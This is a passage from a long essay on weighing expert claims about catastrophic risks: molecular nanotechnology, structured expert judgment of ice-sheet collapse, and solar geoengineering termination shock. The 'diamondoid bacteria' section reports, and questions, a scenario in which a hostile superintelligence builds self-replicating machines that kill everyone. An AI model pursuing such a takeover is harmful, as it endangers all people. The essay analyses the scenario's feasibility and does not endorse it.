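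Drexler's second letter described a factory in which computers, conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a controlled way, without enzymes, living cells or swarms of roaming nanobots. He argued that holding molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules apart. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose different conditions or aim for a different product. He referred readers to *Nanosystems* for the calculations and said that the remaining problems belonged to systems engineering.

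Smalley complained that Drexler had abandoned their discussion of real chemistry and gone back to his "mechanical world". But Smalley's last letter also contains his best argument. He argued that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions and the arm controls only a few of those dimensions. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably this way.

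The length of that list is the crux of the exchange. If it is long, Drexler can choose from it to avoid the failures, but if it has only three entries, his factory cannot be built. Neither man had an argument or an experiment that could settle the question. Smalley ended by telling Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children" with a self-replicating mechanical nanobot, although Drexler had written in his previous letter that his factories contained no such thing.

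A novice who followed Goldman's advice to look at interests would have found them on both sides. Smalley was a leading advocate of federal funding for nanotechnology and believed that talk of its dangers threatened public support. Drexler had spent two decades on the idea and argued that the danger of abuse made vigorous American research imperative. In June 2004 he wrote to the magazine again. According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but of none who would endorse the argument that controlled synthesis needs water. The New Atlantis (2004) went further and wrote that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler.

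The physicist Richard Jones came closer to doing so, because he criticised the rigid machines that Drexler had actually proposed. He thought their supporters underestimated the conditions the machines would have to work in, not that the machines broke any physical law. Heat shakes a machine of this size so violently that its parts would have difficulty keeping the close tolerances engineers take for granted, and surfaces that small tend to stick when they should slide. Living cells have soft parts that tolerate the shaking and even use it. Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?*, which discusses an article Jones wrote in 2008, presents a choice between diamond-like robots and "soft" machines that imitate biology. His criticism makes the claim less likely without ruling it out, and is much easier to test than a claim of "never".

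### Two official panels

Drexler asked for an independent scientific review in both of his letters. In an earlier RAND report, *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, Nelson and Shipbaugh had suggested that a careful and objective assessment of feasibility could help prevent technological surprises from abroad. Two official bodies soon had the chance to carry out such a review.

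In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the benefits of nanotechnology, its risks to health, safety and the environment, and whether it needed new regulation. The engineer Ann Dowling chaired the working group, whose members included physical scientists, a specialist in occupational medicine, a philosopher, an environmental campaigner and a consumer advocate. Its July 2004 report discussed self-replicating machines in an annex. The group had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or in industry. It instead recommended research on manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes, which people might already be inhaling.

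The American panel went further into the subject, although Congress had given it an odd question. A law of 3 December 2003 required a study of the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules jostle about and settle into a pattern, as water does when it freezes. Drexler had instead proposed a machine that puts each molecule in its place. The study was published as the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). Its 23-member committee included university scientists, industrial researchers, an economist, a member of a technology bar association, the founder of the X Prize and a man from a community church in California, but neither Drexler nor Smalley. Mark Welland, who had sat on the British working group, was a consultant. The chemist George Whitesides, one of the outside reviewers, had already told MIT Technology Review that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas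 had, if anything, declined as real expertise grew.

In the chapter *Molecular Self-Assembly*, the committee quickly answered Congress's question, concluding that self-assembly is feasible for materials and simple devices because manufacturers already use it to make both. It can't produce very complex objects by itself, because it has no way to correct errors. If each part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being placed incorrectly, an object with a thousand parts will contain an error about 10% of the time, and one with a million parts will practically never come out right.

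The committee then chose to consider the broader question of whether factories could build complex products with molecular precision. Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory, and calculating that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, which appeared decades before anyone reached space. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the error rates, speed or efficiency of such systems, or the range of reactions they could carry out, which was the question Smalley and Drexler had been unable to settle.

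The committee wanted basic experiments and "proof-of-principle" studies, and recommended funding researchers who could produce demonstrations that connect with the theory. It assessed the factory but not the threat. Its members decided that standards and guidelines for the more futuristic topics would be "premature and speculative at best", and that they would address "potential real risks rather than perceived risks". A reader looking for a verdict on grey goo therefore has only the other panel's statement that it saw no evidence.

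### The retreat from grey goo

By June 2004 Drexler had given up the idea that self-replicating machines might run wild by accident. That month he and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that efficient manufacturing never needs a machine that can copy itself unaided. A factory could make the parts for a second factory, much as a machine shop can make lathes, without either factory being able to move around and gather its own raw materials. Runaway replicators remained possible in theory, they said, but somebody would have to build one on purpose, which would be difficult. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that fear of runaway replicators had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from serious issues.

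He had an obvious motive for wanting the fear to go away, but his argument doesn't depend on it. The argument removes the accident from the claim and leaves the technology and its deliberate abuse. Phoenix and Treder (2008), in *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, accordingly identify the main danger as the availability and misuse of molecular manufacturing. This different threat claim needs the same chemistry and engineering, but its last step is a question for experts on war and arms control instead of biologists.

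### The Oxford survey

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a conference on global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire that asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are some of the medians.

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
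|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Nanotechnology weapons, which nobody knew how to build, tied with AI as the most likely cause of extinction on the list and scored slightly higher than all wars combined. They also scored higher than nanotechnology accidents, which fits Phoenix and Drexler's earlier shift in concern from accidents to deliberate use as weapons.

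Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and counting those as zeros could change the results a lot. Suppose nine people answer 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10 and 20%. The median is 5%, but it falls to 1% if four others left the box blank and meant zero. Sandberg and Bostrom also warned of biases such as the availability heuristic, which is judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. Examples would have come easily that week, as Reason reported that speakers at the conference presented AI and nanotechnology as risks to humanity's existence, and nuclear war and nuclear terrorism as lesser risks.

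The survey report doesn't give the number of respondents or their fields. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, and the questionnaire covered only the claim as a whole, not the individual steps it depends on. The 5% figure records that audience's impression and gives no information about whether the chemistry works.

### "Diamondoid bacteria"

Debate about AI brought molecular machines back into public argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used them as an example of the least a hostile superintelligence could do. In his scenario, it makes "diamondoid bacteria", solar-powered machines that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same time. *grey goo is unlikely*, a post on the forum LessWrong, set this scenario against Smalley's old argument that precise chemistry needs something like an enzyme.

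A computational physicist who blogs as titotal took a more useful approach and looked up what had been done in the laboratory. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023) traced the phrase to a September 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky and did not find it in the scientific literature. To most chemists, "diamondoid" means a family of small, cage-shaped hydrocarbons, but supporters of molecular manufacturing use the word for almost any strong, stiff material, including sapphire. A specialist who looked up "diamondoid bacteria" would probably conclude that somebody had made it up.

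In the early 2000s, however, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a real research programme, the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. All of the publications it listed appeared to be theoretical. In one, the researchers simulated a tool meant to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The better of the two versions failed four times out of five, and the calculations suggested that two such tools would fuse if they met. A later paper reported that a more advanced simulation worked every time. titotal, a physicist in a neighbouring speciality, found this hard to believe but did not know enough about that type of simulation to judge it, and so was in the position of Goldman's novice.

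The only experimental group to take part was that of Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. He had joined after criticising the whole idea in a 2004 debate, when he called even the most basic step "practically near-impossible". When titotal emailed him to ask what had happened, Moriarty replied that his group had spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few blurry images of its surface. Diamond surfaces and the fine probes for examining them are both hard to prepare. Since the researchers couldn't see the atoms reliably, they would not have known whether they had moved any. They then turned to silicon and used mechanical force to flip a kind of atomic switch, which is far from a factory but puts one entry on Smalley's list.

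Moriarty thought Yudkowsky's scenario was "a long, long, loooong way" off. Researchers had first used probes to arrange single atoms into letters 33 years earlier, but nobody had yet used them to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that Drexler's kind of factory would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it ever came. The supporters' own forecasts had been too early. In 1995 Drexler was suggesting 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed 2010 at the latest.

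The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that this missed the point. He accepted that ordinary human science probably wouldn't produce such machines soon, but wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. He put the chance that a diamond-like nanofactory is possible in principle at about 80%, or 95% if any material would do. He guessed that there was a 50% chance of our seeing some very powerful nanofactory, but only a 5% chance that it would be made of diamondoid. titotal put the chance that the diamond version was possible at between 0 and 10%, but agreed that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria was almost certainly possible. titotal expected experiments to hold the research back, because they need samples, equipment and people, whereas Kokotajlo thought that a superintelligence with a nation of willing helpers could build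 an automated laboratory in a year or two. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his 50%, and suspected that titotal's numbers were made up too.

titotal's estimate was for a world in which AI speeds up research only modestly, mainly by helping with code and some calculations. As a description of theoretical work, that is already out of date. It has held up better for the experiments, because the diamond still needs polishing.

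Yudkowsky wrote that he now mostly talked about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of known ways to build diamond structures. If 5 of the 50 percentage points in Kokotajlo's estimate belong to diamondoid, ruling it out lowers the estimate only to 45 out of 95, or about 47%, assuming the failure of diamond is no evidence against other materials. But another commenter pointed out that stiffness was supposed to let these machines work with atomic precision. Without it, a designer is back with something like biology, where parts drift, steps often fail, and the system needs constant repair. Anyone who drops diamond therefore also loses part of the original argument for expecting the machines to be so powerful, and should lower their estimate by more than three points.

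### Was the silence evidence?

For most of this history, hardly any specialist published a detailed assessment of Drexler's claim, and both sides drew conclusions from what the other had failed to say. Drexler told Smalley that Smalley's attack might lead people to suspect that "no one has identified a valid criticism". He added that his own analysis had withstood a decade of scrutiny. Smalley wrote that Drexler, by failing to provide a working strategy, had implicitly agreed that the idea could not work. The British working group also relied partly on silence, citing the lack of peer-reviewed evidence and mainstream interest.

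Goldman's test for endorsements, which compares how likely they are if a claim is true and if it is false, also works for silence. Suppose there was a 95% chance that nobody would publish a proper check of a false claim, since doing so earns little credit, and a 90% chance that nobody would publish one of a true claim, since it would look just as odd from outside. Someone who gave the claim a 50% chance of being true should lower that to about 49% after hearing nothing. These percentages are invented, but there are real reasons to think the two chances are close. One critic with a Harvard PhD said anonymously that Drexler's ideas weren't worth criticising, and a scientist who feels that way will not spend a year reading *Nanosystems* to check.

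A failed experiment is more informative. Suppose a competent laboratory would fail at an early step 60% of the time even if the technology will eventually work, and 95% of the time if it never will. A failure would then lower the probability that the technology will work from 50% to about 39%. Moriarty's ten months are evidence of this kind, though they come from a single group and concern only diamond. titotal found barely any mention of the research after 2013, but this is harder to interpret, because the problem could have been too hard or the money, always short, could have run out.

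Many scientists gave an opinion, usually a negative one. But if Drexler was right that they accepted Smalley's conclusion and not his argument, they may have been following a famous colleague, in which case, by Goldman's calculation, their opinions add nothing to his. Moriarty's opinion deserves more weight than theirs because he had tried the experiment. He gave his full account only after a blogger emailed him specific questions about his own part of the problem.

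## Ice-sheet collapse: weighting experts by tested performance

Drexler's critics gave many opinions, but nobody had checked how well any of them judged uncertain questions. Researchers who study the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets have tried to do this by testing experts first and then weighting their opinions by the results.

Predicting how much the ice sheets will raise sea level requires several sciences. Atmospheric physicists study how warmer air melts the surface of the ice. Oceanographers study how much warm seawater reaches the floating ice shelves and thins them from below. The shelves hold back the glaciers behind them, so glaciologists have to estimate how much faster the glaciers will flow as the shelves thin. Some researchers also think that losing a shelf could expose ice cliffs too tall to support their own weight, which would collapse one after another.

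Models disagree about how much the sea will rise. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected a rise of about 0.7 metres by 2100 under high emissions. A later projection, from a model in which ice cliffs collapse, was 1.5 metres. Observations can't yet show which is right. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the satellite record covered only about 25 years, too short to separate a trend from the ice sheets' natural fluctuations, so they asked experts for numerical estimates.

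### How the classical model scores an expert

The mathematician Roger Cooke, one of the paper's five authors, developed its method in the 1980s. He named it the classical model after classical hypothesis testing, because it treats each expert as a hypothesis that the data might reject.

An expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every quantity. The truth should have a 5% chance of falling below the first, an even chance of falling on either side of the second, and a 5% chance of exceeding the third. Experts do this for the target quantities, which nobody knows, and for seed questions, whose answers the organisers can check. One seed question in a 2013 ice-sheet study asked how much mass Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost, on average, in 2009/2010.

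The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the bottom bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the top one. With 20 seed questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. Suppose that one expert's counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4. Eight true answers lie outside this expert's 90% ranges, when only two should. The classical model measures the mismatch with the statistic

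T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers in a bin, p is the expected share, and Σ means adding up the four bins. Here that gives

T = 40 × [0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05)] ≈ 12.4

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. For such an expert, T roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, so a T of 12.4 gives a score of about 0.006. The score is not the probability that the expert is well calibrated.

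The score falls steeply as more answers land in the outer bins.

| True answers in the four bins | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12.4 | 0.006 |

A well-calibrated expert can still give ranges too wide to be useful, so experts also receive an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the organisers find the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and, for a seed question, the true answer. They extend it by 10% at each end and compare the expert's distribution with one that makes every value in the interval equally likely. The score for each question is Σ p ln(p/r), where p is the probability the expert assigns to each bin and r is the share of the interval that the bin covers. The organisers then average the scores over the questions. If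 the extended interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, while one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores about 0.55.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores if the calibration score reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. Suppose the expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 always gave the narrower kind of range, and a colleague with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 always gave the wider kind. Their products are 0.006 × 1.15 ≈ 0.007 and 0.62 × 0.55 ≈ 0.34, so the colleague gets about 50 times as much weight, or all of it if the cut-off is 0.01. Narrow ranges seldom make up for poor calibration. In the 2019 study, the calibration scores spanned seven orders of magnitude, while the information scores differed by a factor of about three.

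The cut-off also discourages gaming, because it means experts can maximise their expected long-run weight only by saying what they really think. The theory doesn't specify where the cut-off should be. Organisers can try each possible value and keep the one that makes the combined answer score best on the seed questions, which is known as optimised weighting.

The organisers combine the answers by taking a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions. Averaging their percentiles instead can make the combined answer far too confident. If one expert is sure that the answer lies between 0 and 10 and another is sure that it lies between 90 and 100, averaging their percentiles gives a range of 45 to 55, which both consider impossible.

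### Two workshops

Bamber and colleagues held two workshops in early 2018, one in Washington with 13 experts and one near London with nine. According to their supplement, they looked for people with recent publications on ice sheets and tried not to take several from the same research group. Nine others declined, five because they did not wish to take part.

The experts answered 16 seed questions from their own field. They then estimated the build-up of snow, the runoff of meltwater and the discharge of ice into the sea for each of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They gave estimates for four dates under two scenarios, in which warming levels off in 2100 at 2 °C or 5 °C above preindustrial temperatures, making 72 target quantities in all. Because the organisers specified the temperatures, the ice experts didn't have to judge how strongly the climate responds to emissions, which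 is a question for other scientists. The experts discussed the target questions face to face, unlike the anonymous members of a Delphi study, but wrote down their answers privately. Bamber and colleagues showed them preliminary combined results on the second day, and few changed their answers.

The experts also estimated how likely extreme outcomes were to occur together. For example, they estimated the probability that Greenland's runoff would exceed its 95th percentile if its discharge exceeded its own. If the two processes were unrelated, that probability would be 5%. As with the links of a threat claim, these dependencies greatly affect the combined estimate. The combined 95th percentile for 2300 at 5 °C was 823 cm if the three ice sheets were independent and 966 cm with the dependence the experts expected. Adding the three separate 95th percentiles, as if the extremes always coincided,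 would have given 1,208 cm.

Even specialists misread the questions. The organisers discarded one expert's answers from each workshop, because one had understood the three processes differently and the other had misinterpreted the baseline. Four of the 22 experts had also counted all the ice that would flow into the sea, although some of the ice resting on the seabed already displaces water and would not raise sea level. One of those four had a large weight, so the organisers corrected that expert's figures afterwards. A crop scientist who has to imagine an asteroid winter would probably find the task harder than these glaciologists did, since they were answering questions about their own field.

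Of the 20 remaining experts, eight reached the cut-off of 0.01, and two of them together had 58% of the weight. The table gives the eight experts' combined estimate of how much the ice sheets will add to sea level after 2000, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Year | Warming of 2 °C | Warming of 5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10 cm (1 to 27) | 12 cm (1 to 38) |
| 2100 | 26 cm (3 to 81) | 51 cm (7 to 178) |
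| 2200 | 72 cm (5 to 231) | 130 cm (5 to 750) |
| 2300 | 120 cm (0 to 426) | 225 cm (14 to 988) |

Other sources, such as the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers, bring total sea-level rise by 2100 to 111 cm at 5 °C of warming, with a 90% range of 62 to 238 cm. In 2013 the IPCC estimated that ice sheets would contribute 19 cm under high emissions, and the top of its "likely" range was 35 cm. The comparable upper figure from the workshops was 94 cm.

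### What the weighting changed

The supplement also gives equal-weight results for 2100 at 5 °C. These leave out about 8 cm that the headline figures include for ice loss continuing at its 2000–2010 rate.

| Experts counted | Weights | Extremes | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight above the cut-off | By performance | Linked | 43 cm | 170 cm |
| The same eight | Equal | Linked | 46 cm | 179 cm |
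| The top two (optimised cut-off) | By performance | Independent | 51 cm | 130 cm |
| All 20 | Equal | Independent | 81 cm | 177 cm |

The last two rows assume independence, so they can be compared with each other but not with the first two. (The 51 cm matches the headline figure only by coincidence.) The weights given to the eight experts who passed the test made little difference, but leaving the others out made much more. Going from all 20 experts to the top two lowered the median by 30 cm, a large difference for anyone designing a sea wall.

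Individually, most of the excluded experts did very badly on the seed questions, and the lowest calibration score was about 0.00000001. But the equal-weight combination of all 20 experts had a calibration score of 0.13, so it would have passed the test that 12 of them failed. Pooling experts who disagree produces wide ranges, which catch more of the true answers. The two-expert combination had a better calibration score, 0.52, and was more informative. Its answer is more useful if it is right, but the seed questions gave no reason to reject the higher answer from the equal-weight combination.

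### Earlier and later estimates

Bamber and Aspinall (2013) had already applied the classical model to the ice sheets. They said they aimed to quantify the uncertainty, not remove it. Resources' *Quantifying uncertainty on thin ice* shows the experts' answers from a 2010 survey and its 2012 repeat, and notes that performance weighting generally gave the narrowest ranges. The median for 2100 was 29 cm, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm, at a warming of about 3.5 °C. In a follow-up for 3 °C, weighting had the same effect as in the later study. Equal weights for all nine experts gave a median of 58 cm, while performance weighting, which kept two of them, gave 31 cm. Bamber and colleagues included these results in a briefing note sent to the experts before the 2018 workshops, which may have anchored some of the new answers to the old ones.

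De Vries and van de Wal, in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, objected that the 2013 paper barely discussed its most important finding, that the experts disagreed strongly. They wanted the analysis to preserve this lack of consensus. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied by further analysing the alternative that De Vries and van de Wal had proposed. The objection has some force when readers see only the pooled result, because a wide range can mean either that every expert is unsure or that several are sure of incompatible things. In the second case, asking the experts why can reveal more.

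The experts became less certain between the two studies. The scenarios differ, but a crude interpolation of the 2018 results to 3.5 °C gives a median of about 30 cm, almost the same as before, and a 95th percentile of about 120 cm, up from 84 cm. Bamber and colleagues attribute the high figures partly to new research on collapsing ice cliffs and on how Antarctica behaved in earlier warm periods. They call this "negative learning", in which scientists discover that a problem is more complicated than they had thought.

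Later work has mostly analyzed the 2018 answers in more detail. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*, traced most of the uncertainty for this century to surface melting in Greenland and how well ice shelves hold back glaciers in Antarctica. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* uses the elicitation to show that ignoring dependence can make extreme outcomes seem less likely than they are.

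*Scalable Delphi* reports a rerun of the exercise with panels of five simulated experts, using two language models that are now outdated. For 2050 at 5 °C, both models gave medians of about 6.5 cm, roughly half the human panel's figure. For 2300, one model's median was still about half the human figure, while the other's was nearly equal to it, so the models' estimates differed from each other about as much as from the human panel's. Adding observations published after 2018 to the briefing lowered one model's medians by 11 to 28%. This test takes little effort and can show which estimates new data might change. It is weak evidence that the human estimates were too high, because nobody knows whether the original experts would have reacted the same way, and the models' training data may have included the 2019 paper.

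### Does weighting make the answer more accurate?

People usually commission these studies because the target quantities are hard to observe, which makes it hard to check whose estimates of them turn out to be right. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the seed questions.

Experts generally score poorly on seed questions. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke looked at 33 studies and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) reanalysed 45 studies and found that 75% of 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. These results are a good reason to ask seed questions even if one doubts the weights, since an expert's reputation would not have revealed the poor calibration.

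It is less clear that the weights solve it. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an earlier comparison by Cooke and Louis Goossens, in which performance weighting beat equal weighting in 44 of 45 cases. The test favored performance weighting, because they judged the winner by the classical model's own formula, the product of the calibration and information scores, and used the same seed questions that had set the weights.

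Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, addressed the second problem. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one of their 33 studies when they scored it on the same questions they had used to set the weights. They then cross-validated it by splitting the seed questions, setting the weights with one part and scoring the combination on the other. With 16 questions, for example, an analyst might set the weights with ten and test them on the other six, then repeat this with other splits. Bamber and colleagues cite such tests as showing that performance weighting is more accurate and more informative than equal weighting. Cooke co-wrote both papers, so an outside check is useful.

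Calleo tested weighting schemes in simulations, where the analyst decides which experts are well calibrated and can generate as many new questions as needed. Calleo invented panels of eight experts, some of them biased or overconfident, gave them 20 seed questions, and scored their combined judgments on 40 new ones. Performance weights without a cut-off had errors 16 to 19% smaller than equal weights. Optimised weights, which put nearly everything on one or two experts, had errors ranging from 6% smaller to 1% larger. If real panels behave like these, weighting helps, but choosing the cut-off by optimisation loses most of the benefit. These results support the decision by Bamber and colleagues to keep eight experts rather than two.

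Another weakness is the small number of seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites the decision analyst Robert Clemen's view that the method probably needs more than ten. The median in Calleo's 45 studies was ten, and with ten questions a well-calibrated expert should expect an average of only 0.5 true answers in each outer bin. Adding questions would take more of the experts' time.

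Seed questions are also less useful when they resemble one another. Eight of the 21 seed questions in a study of political violence asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, once for each of eight regions. An unexpected worldwide surge would put all eight answers in the top bin, giving even a well-calibrated expert a very low score. Calleo estimated that the 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. In a simulation with 50 strongly related questions, half of the well-calibrated experts scored below 0.026. Correcting for this made the scores fairer to individual experts but did not make the combined answers more accurate. Seed questions about glaciers could have the same problem if they all concern one unusually warm summer.

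In the political violence study, all 15 experts who had answered every question scored below 0.001, and optimised weighting still gave one of them 98% of the weight. The method always identifies a best expert, even when nobody on the panel is good enough, so an analyst should check the raw scores before trusting the weights.

### Which field should the seed questions come from?

Bamber and colleagues took the seed questions for the ice sheets from the experts' own field. They recomputed the combination of expert judgments 16 times, leaving out a different question each time, and the scores barely changed. This suggests that no single question had much effect on the scores, but all 16 came from the same field, so the test doesn't show what would have happened with questions from oceanography.

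No single field covers a claim that runs from impact physics to crop science. If the organisers test everyone on the same mixture of questions, a crop scientist's guesses about dust clouds will affect the weight given to their judgments about crops. The organisers could instead test each specialist only on the link he or she will judge. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) describes a related experiment, in which the "experts" were language models answering exam questions in many subjects. With 50 seed questions per subject, separate classical-model weights for each subject gave 87.4% correct answers, against 86.8% for one set of weights across all subjects. With only five questions per subject, the single set did better, by 86.5% to 85.9%. The differences are small and people may behave differently, but there is probably a real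 trade-off, because tests specific to a link are more relevant but require a good set of questions for each link.

Skill on the seed questions must also carry over to the targets. Cross-validation can't test this, because the questions it holds back are also seed questions. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* warns that it is hard to calibrate experts against known data when the phenomenon is unprecedented and its causes are poorly understood. Ballantyne's examples suggest that skill transfers when the two problems have the same structure. Estimating last year's melt in Iceland and the collapse of West Antarctica both require an expert to know how uncertain to be. But questions about recent measurements may favour people who expect the future to resemble the past, which it would not if the ice sheet collapsed. Performance weighting lowered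 the median in both ice-sheet studies. It may have done so by removing experts who were too confident in high numbers or by favouring experts who underrate sudden change, and the scores can't show which.

Seed questions also test estimates of only one quantity at a time. Experts who did well on them got just as much influence over the estimates of how extremes depend on one another, although that is a different skill and nobody had tested it. Organisers could at least try to test it with pairs of past measurements, by asking how often a year of extreme runoff was also a year of extreme discharge.

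For some links, there is nothing suitable to measure. Before RHIC started, someone could have asked the physicists to predict the spread of particle velocities in its first collisions. The Moon argument depended on that spread, and it would soon be measured. There was no such question for the first condition on their list, whether strange matter is stable in bulk, because nobody had any strange matter to test.

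## Solar geoengineering: assessment panels, surveys and opposed teams

If scientists saw that a major ice sheet was about to collapse, governments might try to save it by cooling the planet. Solar geoengineering, or solar radiation modification, would do this by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. In the version that researchers have studied most, aircraft would maintain a thin haze of particles in the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by up to 0.5 °C for about a year and a half, according to *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Erbach, 2026). Nobody has tried solar geoengineering on a scale that would affect the climate.

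The haze would mask the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. Its particles would fall out within a few years, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing them, perhaps for a century. If the flights stopped while the haze was masking a lot of warming, much of that warming would arrive within a decade or two, which researchers call termination shock. It depends heavily on what people would do, unlike the collapse of an ice sheet.

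### The links in the claim

| Link | Who can judge it |
|---|---|
| The haze is masking a lot of warming | Climate policy researchers, economists |
| Something stops the flights | Aviation engineers, security and conflict researchers |
| Nobody restarts them in time | Economists, political scientists |
| Temperatures rise quickly | Climate physicists |
| The rapid warming does great harm | Ecologists, crop scientists, historians of collapse |

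Climate modellers have often simulated how temperatures would rise if solar geoengineering ended, usually by assuming that a very large programme stops instantly and permanently. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, complained that almost nobody had asked how or why a programme would stop. They tried to answer this themselves, although Irvine is a climate scientist and the question is mostly about aircraft, economies and wars.

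They began with the physics, which includes two delays that would slow the warming. The amount of haze would shrink by a factor of about 2.7 each year, leaving 92% after a month and half after about eight months. The oceans also take time to warm, so even if all the haze vanished overnight, only about 7% of the eventual warming would appear within a month, a quarter within a year and half within a decade.

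Multiplying the two effects gives an upper limit on the early warming. After a month, 8% of the haze has gone and the climate has shown at most 7% of its response to that loss, so at most about 0.6% of the masked warming has returned. If the haze had been masking 2 °C, that is about 0.01 °C. After a year, 63% of the haze has gone and the climate has shown at most 25% of its response, so the limit is about 0.3 °C. After a decade, nearly all the haze has gone and about 1 °C has returned. The operators would therefore have at least a few months to resume flights before much of the warming returned.

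The same figures can be used to estimate how large a programme must be to pose this danger. Parker and Irvine took 0.2 °C of extra warming per decade as a possible threshold for a shock. About half of the masked warming returns in the first decade, so abruptly ending a programme that masks less than 0.4 °C would not reach this threshold. Operators could safely end a larger programme by phasing it out over about 50 years for each degree masked.

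### Would anyone let it happen?

In *Double Catastrophe*, Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) thought that people would have a strong incentive to keep the flights going, so they looked for events that would leave nobody able to, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic that killed a large part of humanity. The survivors would be farming by hand, with little trade, while temperatures rose by perhaps 2 °C per decade. They might not know which crops to plant, or might not have the right seeds. Baum and colleagues thought the survivors might adapt, but could not rule out human extinction.

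They would decide whether to deploy the haze by comparing the chance that advanced civilisation ends permanently with and without it. They did not put numbers into this comparison. For illustration, if a programme had a 10% chance of meeting a catastrophe large enough to stop it, and termination shock raised the chance of civilisation never recovering from 5% to 10%, the haze would add half a percentage point to the risk. It would be worthwhile only if it reduced the danger from climate change itself by more than that.

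Parker and Irvine traced the steps from various causes to a termination shock, and thought most of them would be easy to interrupt. A terrorist attack would cause a shock only if it disabled much of a fleet of hundreds of aircraft, probably at many airfields, and nobody brought spare aircraft into service in the following months. An economic collapse would have to be enormous. If rebuilding and running the system cost $50 billion in the first year, as they assumed, world output would have to fall by more than 90% before this exceeded 1% of the combined output of the 20 largest economies. The United States or China could pay for it alone with 1% of its output even after losing 70% of its economy. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. Political opponents would have to stop every other capable country from continuing the program. This makes a shock less likely,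 but it also means that countries suffering droughts because of the haze might be unable to end it.

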